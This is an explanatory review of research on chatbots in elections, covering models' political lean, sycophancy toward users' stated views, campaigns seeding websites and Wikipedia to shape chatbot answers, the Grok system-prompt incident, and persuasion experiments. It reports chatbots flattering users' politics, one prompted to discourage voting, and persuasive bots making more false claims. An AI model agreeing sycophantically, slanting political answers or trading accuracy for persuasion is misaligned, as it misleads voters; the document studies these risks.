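Researchers usually measure a model's leanings by asking it survey questions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 American voters. They then placed the models on common scales with the politicians, judges and voters who had faced the same choices, putting those who often gave the same answers close together.

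When tested on bills, most models fell between the two parties, but on the survey questions every model was on the Democratic side, and a few were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. They may look more moderate on bills and court cases partly because the descriptions rarely reveal which side is conservative, so the models' votes are mixed.

A model with a moderate overall score can also take strong positions on single issues. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing, so a voter who asks it only about policing gets strongly conservative answers. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

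Much of this lean seems to arise in post-training. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after that step. The models were mostly near the political centre before it, and all three were close to strong Democrats afterwards. During post-training, developers typically have people rank several answers to the same prompt, then train the model towards the kind of answer that ranks highly. The raters' tastes and the developer's guidelines on good political answers can both affect the result, but outsiders have not established which causes the shift.

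Most conversations don't force a choice between "support" and "oppose", so the researchers also sent five newer models 1,019 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT. A panel of three other models judged 64% to 81% of each model's answers to be neutral. Among the rest, liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model. The gap was 6 percentage points for the original ChatGPT answers and 24 for Mistral Large 3. Grok 4.1 Fast had a gap of only 7 points, but it gave many liberal answers as well as more conservative ones than any other model. The judges often disagreed, so the exact figures are uncertain.

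### Answers that follow the user

Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter, spent hours discussing his 2026 ballot with ChatGPT. He called it "just kind of a people pleaser" that speaks well of whatever the user leans towards, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026). Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. Sycophancy probably also comes from post-training, because human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

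*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) measured it in six current systems with 7,500 scripted conversations. The scripted users first revealed a randomly assigned view through small talk, such as being strongly for or against legal abortion, then asked a plain question ("So should abortion be legal?") and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The averages in the table cover only answers that took a position, and the range runs from the lowest to the highest average among the groups of users.

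| System | Answers that took no position | Range of average answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers to compare |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 told liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered conservative users a compromise. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. The ranges for DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok are based on a minority of answers. Only GPT-5.5's result on abortion holds under the strictest check, which gives every missing answer the score that most weakens the finding.

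Declining the direct question did not keep a conversation neutral. By then, DeepSeek and Mistral had already replied to four statements of the user's views, agreeing more each time. All six systems sided with users about pineapple on pizza, so they can follow a user's view, and their restraint on abortion must have another cause. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics and believers practically the same answer. Grok's answers scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user had revealed nothing, and 6.8 with strong sceptics.

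A single sentence about the user can change which party a model's answers lean toward. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans to six models. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. When it introduced the user as a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to between 85% and 93%.

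Part of that difference arises because a share that starts above 70% has little room to rise. But the researchers also asked the models which answer the unidentified user wanted to hear, and the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. When asked who that user was, they mostly named a researcher, pollster or academic. The left lean in many tests may therefore come partly from models adapting their answers to the kind of person who runs tests. Ordinary voters rarely ask multiple-choice questions, so a chatbot may answer them differently.

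Models differ in which information about a user sways their answers. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models either a description of the user's political group or a first-person opinion with no group attached. The models that shifted their answers most in response to group descriptions tended to shift least in response to opinions, and vice versa. Llama 3.3 followed stated opinions, while Kimi K2.5 followed group labels and even shifted slightly against stated opinions. A test that varied only the user's opinions would have rated Kimi as fairly resistant to sycophancy.

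The slant that came from a label was also harder to see. AI judges found that 9% of answers left out one side's facts when the model knew nothing about the user, 20% when it had a label for the user and 28% when it had the user's opinion. A voter who has once told a chatbot which party she belongs to could get slanted answers to later questions that express no opinion. The study used single replies, and the judges' scores agreed only moderately with human ratings.

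The effect also appears in German politics. In 2024, Batzner and colleagues told six models "I am Friedrich Merz", adding his party and a few personal details. The models' answers to German policy statements moved towards the positions of his party, the CDU/CSU.

### What the chatbot finds online

Campaigns have started writing web pages for chatbots to find. *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (The New York Times, 2026) describes the case of Dustin Lloyd, who ran in a 2026 Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. When someone asked a chatbot whom to support, it recommended his opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd published a Q&A about himself on his website, the chatbot's answer favoured him. A progressive group's tool had advised him to improve his website and his presence on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia, and to post on Reddit.

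This evidence covers one candidate and one reported change, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question on different days. But the explanation is plausible for a small race, where a few new paragraphs may make up much of what is online about a candidate. The group's technology chief told Marketplace (*Candidates campaign for AI attention*, 2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over chatbots' answers about them, though he leads the team that built the tool. Beth Simone Noveck, a professor who studies AI and democracy, told The New York Times that the models' unpredictability makes the process very hard to control.

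Better-funded campaigns can go further. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a reprint of a Reuters report, describes a consulting firm's pitch to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The firm proposed hundreds of policy pages, paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and material on Reddit and YouTube. It would then track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the content until the answers matched Minogue's platform. The campaign did not respond to Reuters, so it is unknown whether it bought the plan.

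Wikipedia is an obvious target for anyone trying to slant a chatbot's answers. It accounted for 12.3% of the links that States United counted in chatbot answers about elections, and it was the dominant source on candidates. The research company Caucus AI found that new text on Wikipedia could appear in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes, possibly before another editor had checked it.

A website can also gain influence over chatbots without a campaign behind it. In the *Washington Post*'s test of voter guides, ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, which one man built with AI agents, in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) reports errors on the site, including a profile that merged two candidates with the same name. Copilot repeated another error, crediting a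 senator with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office. ChatGPT's citation rate fell to 4% after the newspaper contacted OpenAI. Ballotpedia, which has a staff of about 90, had been blocking ChatGPT by accident.

Foreign propaganda can enter answers the same way. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video had links to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated claims from it.

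### What the operator changes

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the killing of white farmers, in replies to posts on the social network X about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt that directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then published the prompt and promised closer monitoring.

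People noticed the instruction about South Africa because it produced replies that did not fit the questions. It would have been much harder to detect if it had applied only when users asked about South Africa. A system prompt can have a large effect on a model's answers. Fu and colleagues gave five models a political persona in the system prompt. The persona changed where the models' answers started on the left–right scale but hardly reduced how far a user could then move them.

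An operator can also change a chatbot's politics by releasing a new version. Timoneda ran the same abortion conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. When Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2 out of 10. Grok 4.3's answers to them averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, though it still agreed with conservative users. When refusals were counted as a neutral 5, the overall averages were 5.10 and 4.72, so a test reporting only the overall average would have shown little change. The shift fits xAI's stated aim of offering an alternative to "woke" chatbots, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company intended it.

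### Do slanted answers change minds?

Potter and colleagues ran an experiment with 935 registered American voters before Biden withdrew from the 2024 race. Of these, 695 discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone, but all three consistently favoured Biden. His lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, equivalent to about two voters in 100 switching sides. Biden's supporters hardly changed their views, nearly 20% of Trump's supporters became less supportive of him, and 24% of the neutral participants moved to Biden.

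Neutral voters moved more when the replies favoured Biden more. This correlation cannot show that the slant caused the shift, because the models also differed in fluency, tone and how much they agreed with people. The participants answered straight after the conversation, months before the election, and the models have since been replaced.

In another 2024 experiment, which Potter and colleagues summarise, Fisher and colleagues deliberately gave one model far-left views and another far-right views. People who discussed unfamiliar political topics with a model made decisions closer to its views. Participants with no settled opinion are the easiest to move, as Epstein's experiments with Australian candidates also suggested.

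The best evidence on ordinary answers comes from a more recent study, in which Aldahoul and colleagues asked 1,523 Americans about gun control, immigration, police and taxes. On each topic, the researchers randomly assigned participants to talk to a model for three minutes, or not, before saying whether they supported a specific proposal. They chose the models that leaned furthest left or right on that topic. Some models had a system prompt telling them to argue for their side, and others were told only to stay on the topic and behave naturally.

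The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect. The estimated difference between talking to a left-leaning and a right-leaning one was −0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error excluded the smallest effect the researchers had defined beforehand as meaningful. Telling the models to argue widened the gap by 10.6 points. The average effect across all conversations was 3.5 points, but this came from the models told to argue, so it is weak evidence about voters who ask a plain question.

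The natural result has limits too. The main analysis includes 391 conversations in which participants typed nothing, which makes any effect look smaller. Three minutes is short, and many people already have firm views on guns and taxes. A lean measured with forced choices may also barely show in a natural conversation, leaving participants little slant to respond to. Voters who know nothing about two candidates for a local office could respond more. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* notes that biased web pages could also have larger effects than the hidden instructions it tested.

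### Agreeing with everyone, or leaning one way

Sycophancy would affect an election differently from a common lean, because it hardens the intentions voters already have. Take the four voters nearest the line in the invented survey, two at 48 and two at 55, where a rating above 50 means a vote for candidate B. A chatbot that agrees with each user might move the first pair to 44 and the second to 59, which changes no votes. But if a later B campaign moves everyone 4 points towards B, the first pair only return to 48 and still vote for A. Without the chatbot, they would have reached 52 and voted for B.

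A chatbot that leans towards B with everyone could by itself win the first pair's votes for B, and no change in the other direction would offset them. Even a small lean can therefore matter if enough people use the same chatbot and it leans the same way with all of them. If it instead agrees with users on both sides, the effects largely cancel out.

The effects of agreeing with users on both sides cancel out less if agreement makes one side's supporters more eager to vote than the other's. In Timoneda's study, the systems treated the two sides differently on abortion, and Grok agreed only with conservatives. The experiments here did not test whether such agreement makes people more likely to vote.

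Chatbots may answer undecided voters differently from committed ones. Someone who reveals no preference gives the chatbot little to agree with, so its default political lean matters more. The same chatbot could therefore strengthen committed voters' intentions while pushing undecided voters in a single direction.

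## When a chatbot argues for a candidate

In the best experiment on ordinary answers, chatbots with a political lean changed people's minds only when a system prompt told them to argue. A campaign, a party or a foreign government could write such a prompt. In overt persuasion, the chatbot makes the case for one side, and the voter can question it or object. Several large experiments since 2024 have measured how much these conversations change people's views and what makes a chatbot more persuasive.

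### Rival chatbots in three national elections

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The candidates were Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in the United States, the Liberal Mark Carney and the Conservative Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and Warsaw's liberal mayor Rafał Trzaskowski and the right-wing Karol Nawrocki in Poland.

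The American participants first chose what mattered most to them in the election from a list of either policy issues or personal qualities, then wrote a few sentences about their choice. The chatbot received each participant's answers, preferred candidate and stated likelihood of voting. Its system prompt instructed it to be respectful and fact-based, to begin by acknowledging the participant's views, and to explain why its candidate was better. The software searched the web for current facts when necessary. Each conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

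The table shows the gap between the two groups afterwards, both on the 0–100 preference scale and in the share who said they would vote for each candidate. The Canadian and Polish gaps are for the groups whose chatbots had the standard instructions.

| Election | All participants | Gap in preference (0–100) | Gap in votes for the left-leaning candidate | Gap in votes for the right-leaning candidate |
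|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | 3.1 points (Harris) | 2.2 points (Trump) |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 8.4 points (Carney) | 9.8 points (Poilievre) |
| Poland, first round | 2,118 | 9.9 | 9.5 points (Trzaskowski) | 6.3 points (Nawrocki) |

In Canada, people who talked to a chatbot that argued for Mark Carney moved 4.6 points towards him, and people who talked to one that argued for Pierre Poilievre moved 5.2 points towards Poilievre.

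The chatbots had the largest effect on people who opposed the candidate they argued for. The pro-Harris chatbot shifted Trump supporters 3.9 points towards her. In Canada and Poland, about 10% of people who had not supported the chatbot's candidate switched to him, according to the researchers' replies to the journal's reviewers, published as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025).

Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans moved less because they had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. Epstein's search experiments also found much smaller effects when people knew the candidates. The number of parties may matter too. When the researchers asked Poles about a run-off between the two leading candidates, the gap in votes for Nawrocki doubled to 13.3 points, probably because supporters of the other candidates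 had to choose between these two.

In the United States, the gap in preference was about 3.8 points after conversations about a policy issue and 1.9 points after conversations about a personal quality such as integrity, but this difference is only borderline significant.

### Winning opponents and rousing supporters

The American chatbots gained votes by persuading some opponents and by making some of their own candidate's supporters more willing to vote. Supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by about 2.5 points on average. This may be why vote choice changed by about the same amount among supporters and opponents, although preferences shifted more among opponents.

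The system prompt also told the American chatbots to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. It suggested arguing that a single vote makes no difference, that abstaining is a form of protest, or that badly informed people act more responsibly by staying at home. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot and Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris one were as likely to say they would vote afterwards as before. A single short conversation may be too little to overcome a habit of voting or a sense of duty, so the result does not rule out an effect from repeated messages.

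Lin and colleagues dropped this instruction in Canada and Poland, where the chatbots also did less to mobilise their candidates' supporters. Only the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot reliably raised supporters' likelihood of voting, by 4.4 points compared with the rival chatbot.

### A ballot measure few people had strong views on

In the week before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 501 people on Question 4, a Massachusetts proposal to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. Participants rated their position from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes). Those who began between 20 and 80 talked to a chatbot that argued for either a "yes" or a "no" vote. Afterwards, the two groups' ratings were 22.7 points apart.

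People with firmer views also moved, though by less. Compared with a control group whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs, strong opponents ended up 14.8 points more favourable after talking to the "yes" chatbot, and strong supporters 5.6 points less favourable after talking to the "no" chatbot. These groups had only about 100 to 200 people each, so the exact figures are uncertain. But even the smaller shift exceeds the 2.9-point gap in the presidential election. Referendums and local races, where voters have no party label or years of news coverage to rely on, may therefore be more open to chatbot influence than presidential elections.

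### What remained a month later

More than a month after the American conversations, 84% of participants answered the same questions again. Lin and colleagues estimate that slightly more than a third of the shift in candidate preference remained, or about a quarter if everyone who did not return had gone back to their original view. For vote choice, they estimate that half of the shift towards Harris and just under two thirds of the shift towards Trump remained.

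To get these figures, the researchers checked whether people whose answers had moved a lot right after the conversation were still far from their first answer a month later. But someone who misplaced the slider in the first survey would correct it in both later ones, and the calculation would count the correction as a lasting effect of the conversation. The researchers included the first answer in their model, but this removes only part of the problem.

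Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. A month later, the gap in preference was about a quarter of its original size and too small to distinguish from zero. The gap in votes for Harris was still 3.0 points, but the gap in votes for Trump had vanished. The American evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than "a third" suggests.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* has further evidence that some of the effect lasts. In a British experiment on policy issues, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In the 2024 British trial, about 43% of the voting advice application's effect on party choice remained after the election.

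### Taking away the facts

Lin and colleagues also tested what made the chatbots persuasive by varying their instructions. In Canada and Poland, one version had to avoid facts and evidence. In Poland, another version could not tailor its case to the participant, and a third was told to persuade but given no detailed advice on how.

| Instructions to the chatbot | Gap in preference, Canada | Gap in preference, Poland |
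|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| No facts or evidence | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| No tailoring to the participant | Not tested | 8.4 |
| No advice on how to persuade | Not tested | 8.1 |

When the chatbots argued without facts, they used imagery instead. One reply compared Carney to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener. In Poland, the chatbot that argued for Nawrocki without facts moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his rival.

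The instructions for this version also banned rational argument, counterevidence and critical thinking, and one of the journal's reviewers called them "extremely lobotomizing". The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot loses most of its effect when it can use neither facts nor reasoning, but not how much each contributes. The result still counts against the idea that partisans ignore evidence they dislike.

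Tailoring mattered less than many people expected. In the Polish experiment, the version without it had a slightly smaller effect, but the margin of error means that removing tailoring could have reduced the effect by as much as 6 points or increased it by as much as 3. Campaigns would also need little expertise, since a third version with no advice on how to persuade was about as effective as one with carefully written instructions. There was no clear difference in persuasiveness among GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models in Canada, or between GPT and DeepSeek in Poland.

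### Lower accuracy on the right

Chatbots with the standard instructions were told to be fact-based, but they still made false claims, and those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more of them. Lin and colleagues had Sonar, a Perplexity language model that searches the web, rate each message's accuracy from 0 to 100. In the American experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris one. The gap shrank from about 35 points in the first message to about 9 in the last, mostly because the pro-Trump messages became more accurate.

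The gap also appeared when the researchers had 12 other models write an opening reply to 400 of the participants. The pro-Trump replies scored 49 points lower for accuracy on average. In Canada and Poland, messages for the right-leaning candidates scored about 5 and 6 points lower. In Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about drug policy instead of a politician, the two sides were equally accurate.

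Sonar is itself a language model, and most such models lean left, so its ratings could be biased. To check this, Lin and colleagues had Sonar rate 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had already assessed. Sonar agreed with the fact-checkers' average more closely than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Lin and colleagues also showed 80 of the chatbots' statements, with Sonar's verdicts, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. For every statement, the average response was to agree with the verdict. This second check is weaker, because seeing a verdict first probably pulls people towards it.

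Sonar also sometimes marked a passage down for being one-sided. It gave 20 out of 100 to a passage about Trump's support for school choice, partly because the passage left out the criticism that such policies take money from public schools. It gave 0 to a paragraph praising Harris's transparency and to another praising Trump's integrity. Low scores can therefore reflect ordinary advocacy as well as false statements, which makes them hard to read as error rates. But this alone would not explain such a large gap between the candidates, since both chatbots were arguing for a candidate.

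The less accurate chatbots were not more persuasive. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes one of the researchers, David Rand, as saying, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". But Lin and colleagues did not deliberately vary accuracy, so their results don't show how persuasive a chatbot built to lie would be.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

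*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest set of experiments on this question. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The issues were policies, not candidates. Participants needed only two exchanges to earn their fee, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Afterwards the researchers compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. When a model was told only to be as persuasive as it could, it moved people by 8.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

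| Change to the chatbot | Average gain in effect |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a single 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Prompt to supply facts and evidence instead of the basic prompt | 2.3 points |
| Post-training that picks the most persuasive reply, open-source models | 2.3 points |
| The same post-training, leading commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
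| Information about the user | 0.4 points |

Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A nine-minute conversation contains much more material than such a message, so the extra effect may come from the amount of argument rather than the exchange itself. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. If dialogue helps mainly by holding people's attention for longer, a long, well-written leaflet might be nearly as persuasive, provided people read it.

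Larger models were more persuasive, but size explained little of the difference among the leading commercial models, which different developers had trained further in different ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025 and probably the same size, differed in persuasiveness by more than 3 points. The researchers estimate that training a model with a hundred times the computing power used for the leading models of the time would increase its persuasiveness by about as much.

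The researchers tried two post-training methods. The first, training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, made no reliable difference. For the second, they trained another model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. With this method, a small open-source model moved people by about 9 points instead of 6, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across all their tests, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Someone with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large AI company's help or safeguards.

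The researchers compared eight prompts that told the model how to persuade. The best one told it to supply facts and evidence, and was 27% more effective than the basic prompt. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic prompt: reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", a style of conversation developed for door-to-door campaigning.

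To personalise their arguments, some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and others were also trained on details such as age, gender and party. No method of personalisation added as much as 1 point. This fits the Polish result and suggests that fears about chatbots exploiting detailed personal profiles have so far been exaggerated, at least for single conversations about policy.

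### More claims and more errors

The most persuasive chatbots made the most checkable claims. The researchers counted the claims with GPT-4o, whose counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. When prompted to supply facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This estimate is uncertain because it compares so few prompts. Chatbots that make more claims may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

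The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the post-training and prompting methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point to the most extreme case, a chatbot that combined every technique. The researchers estimated that it would be less accurate but would move people by 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they disagreed at first.

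This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that accuracy and persuasion were unrelated. Both results could hold if people respond to the number of relevant claims and can't tell which ones are false. A model that must produce 25 claims in nine minutes will probably use its best-supported ones first and then turn to weaker ones. Suppose one chatbot makes 10 claims with one error, and a more talkative one makes 25 with five errors. The second would persuade more people because it offered more reasons, not because of its errors, and its listeners would also come away with four more false beliefs. Nobody has yet tested this by varying the number of false claims while keeping the total number of claims the same.

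Voters would therefore be wrong to take a chatbot's use of detail as a sign that it is reliable. The trade-off also puts honest campaigns at a disadvantage. If a campaign removes every claim it can't verify, its chatbot will make fewer claims and probably persuade fewer people than the chatbot of a rival that doesn't check.

### Newer models against campaign advertisements

Unlike these two projects, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots directly with ordinary campaign material, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, in August 2025, participants watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, talked to one of four chatbots, or did neither. The advertisement and the chatbots argued either that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents,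 or that the federal minimum wage should not rise to $15. The table shows how many more participants per hundred took the side being argued than in the comparison group.

| Source of the argument | College fees for immigrants | Against a higher minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
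| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |

A fault in the survey left the minimum wage advertisement blank, so the researchers took its figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. That experiment found an older model, Claude 3.5, about as persuasive as advertisements. The newer models were one and a half to slightly more than two times as persuasive. A conversation takes several times as long as a short video, and the experiment did not hold the time constant.

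The second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on people who disagreed with the chatbot's position. Claude was again the most persuasive and Grok the least. None of the chatbots in the first experiment refused to argue its side, so developers' safeguards may do little to stop users who ask for one-sided political arguments.

Chen and colleagues also reused the same prompt to supply facts, but it no longer helped on average. In the first experiment it made almost no difference to Claude and Grok, helped Gemini a little, and cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. That drop is hard to explain, because the earlier experiments had found the largest gains with GPT models. Newer models may already include many facts when someone asks them to persuade, so asking for more could make the conversation tiring. The advantage of dense factual argument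 may therefore depend on the model and its version, and a campaign would have to test each one.

The advertisement also shows how much a survey can inflate an effect. It moved 13.5 people in every hundred on college fees, but Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Opinions on a single policy are easier to change than votes, and people in a survey watch the whole video and answer immediately. If a chatbot is about twice as persuasive as an advertisement, a conversation in a real campaign might change vote choice by up to 2 points among the people who have it. That is close to the changes in vote choice after the American conversations, which were 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

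### From a changed mind to a signature

Voting is an action, and a change of opinion does not always lead to action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults on petitions about subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. A chatbot tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition, while a control group discussed a non-political topic with a chatbot. To count as having signed, participants had to open a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

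The conversation raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. These effects are large, comparable with or larger than those of face-to-face canvassing for petitions. Participants also gave the organisation about 8 pence more on average.

A chatbot's effect on support for a petition did not predict its effect on signing. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. A strategy based on facts was among the best at changing opinions but raised signing by only 16.2 points, the smallest gain of the eight. A strategy that let the model combine all the others raised it by 23.7 points.

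With only eight strategies, the true relationship could be fairly strong even though the measured correlation was 0.18. The correlations also compare strategies, not individuals, so people whose opinions changed may still have been more likely to sign. But the experiments give good reason to doubt that the chatbot that shifts opinions most in a survey would also win the most votes.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where preferences moved most among a candidate's opponents and the likelihood of voting rose only among supporters. A campaign might therefore gain more by using a chatbot to get its supporters to vote than by using one to argue with its opponents.

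Signing a petition is much easier than voting. It took a minute or two and came straight after the conversation, while a voter may have to register, travel and remember the date weeks later.

### Paid participants and real voters

Almost everyone in these experiments was paid to talk to the chatbot. People who join online survey panels and agree to a study involving AI may be easier for a chatbot to persuade than other people. Lin and colleagues consistently found larger effects among people who trusted AI and smaller effects among politically involved people, who are the most likely to vote.

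Accounts differ on whether participants knew that the chatbot would try to change their minds. Nature Asia (2025), in a press summary of Lin and colleagues' article, states that they did. Lin and colleagues write that, in the American experiment, the instructions called the AI neutral and non-judgemental, and participants learned only at the end that it had been told to persuade them. The researchers' account is more reliable. Once the conversation began, participants could see that the chatbot was arguing for a candidate, but those who believed it was neutral may have been less guarded than voters who open a chatbot with a campaign's name on it.

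None of these experiments measured actual votes in an election. Lin and colleagues told participants the truth before election day to avoid affecting the result, so they could record only what people said they would do. Each participant also heard from only one side. If both American campaigns had used chatbots on the same number of people, most of the effect would have cancelled out.

Campaigns would also have to get people to start and continue the conversation, which Lin and colleagues expect to be a major challenge. In the experiments, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted the most, but they have the least reason to talk to it.

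## How often persuasion reaches voters in daily use

A campaign that builds its own chatbot must first get voters to talk to it. People already use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for other reasons, so whoever controls their instructions could reach a large part of the electorate, but only if the conversations touch on politics. Researchers have estimated how often this happens by asking voters whether they discuss politics with chatbots and by counting the share of conversations that are political. The two estimates are very far apart.

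### What voters report

After the British general election of July 2024, Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 adults who were eligible to vote. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had researched current affairs or political issues with one before the election, or 13% of all eligible voters. The share who used one for the election itself is probably lower, because current affairs include many topics unrelated to it. When asked where they got political information, 9% of respondents named chatbots, 54% television and 36% social media.

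About 40% of respondents who had used chatbots for political information felt that this had influenced their voting intentions, mostly by encouraging them to vote. People are poor judges of what influenced them, so these self-reports can't replace a measurement of the effect.

Use has probably grown since 2024. The newsletter Anchor Change cites a finding by the British think tank Demos that one in five UK adults used a chatbot or an AI search service to find information about the 2026 elections. The 2024 survey asked only about chatbots, so part of the increase may come from the newer question also covering AI search.

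Before the October 2025 Dutch election, the university consortium AlgoSoc asked 1,220 people whether they would ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. Of these, 10% said they were likely to, 13% said they might and 77% said it was unlikely. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) converts the 10% into about 1.8 million citizens, but that is a tenth of the whole population, including children. A tenth of the roughly 13 million eligible voters would be 1.3 million.

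American survey results from the first half of 2026 vary widely with the question asked. About half of adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to learn about politics, and 63% were not comfortable using one to help choose a candidate in the midterms. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, and that young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to do so. Many more were likely to see AI-written summaries in a Google search without asking for them.

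### What the logs count

Company logs record what people type, but each company's logs cover only its own users. Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) covers the first American presidential election in which Claude was available, and *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 American conversations from the last full week of September 2026. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the AI and politics research newsletter Free Systems, uses data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026.

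| Period | Conversations counted | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Related to elections | Under 0.5% |
| Weeks before the November 2024 election | Related to elections | Just over 1% |
| April and May 2026 | Mainly about politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| Late September 2026 | Touching on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Late September 2026 | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
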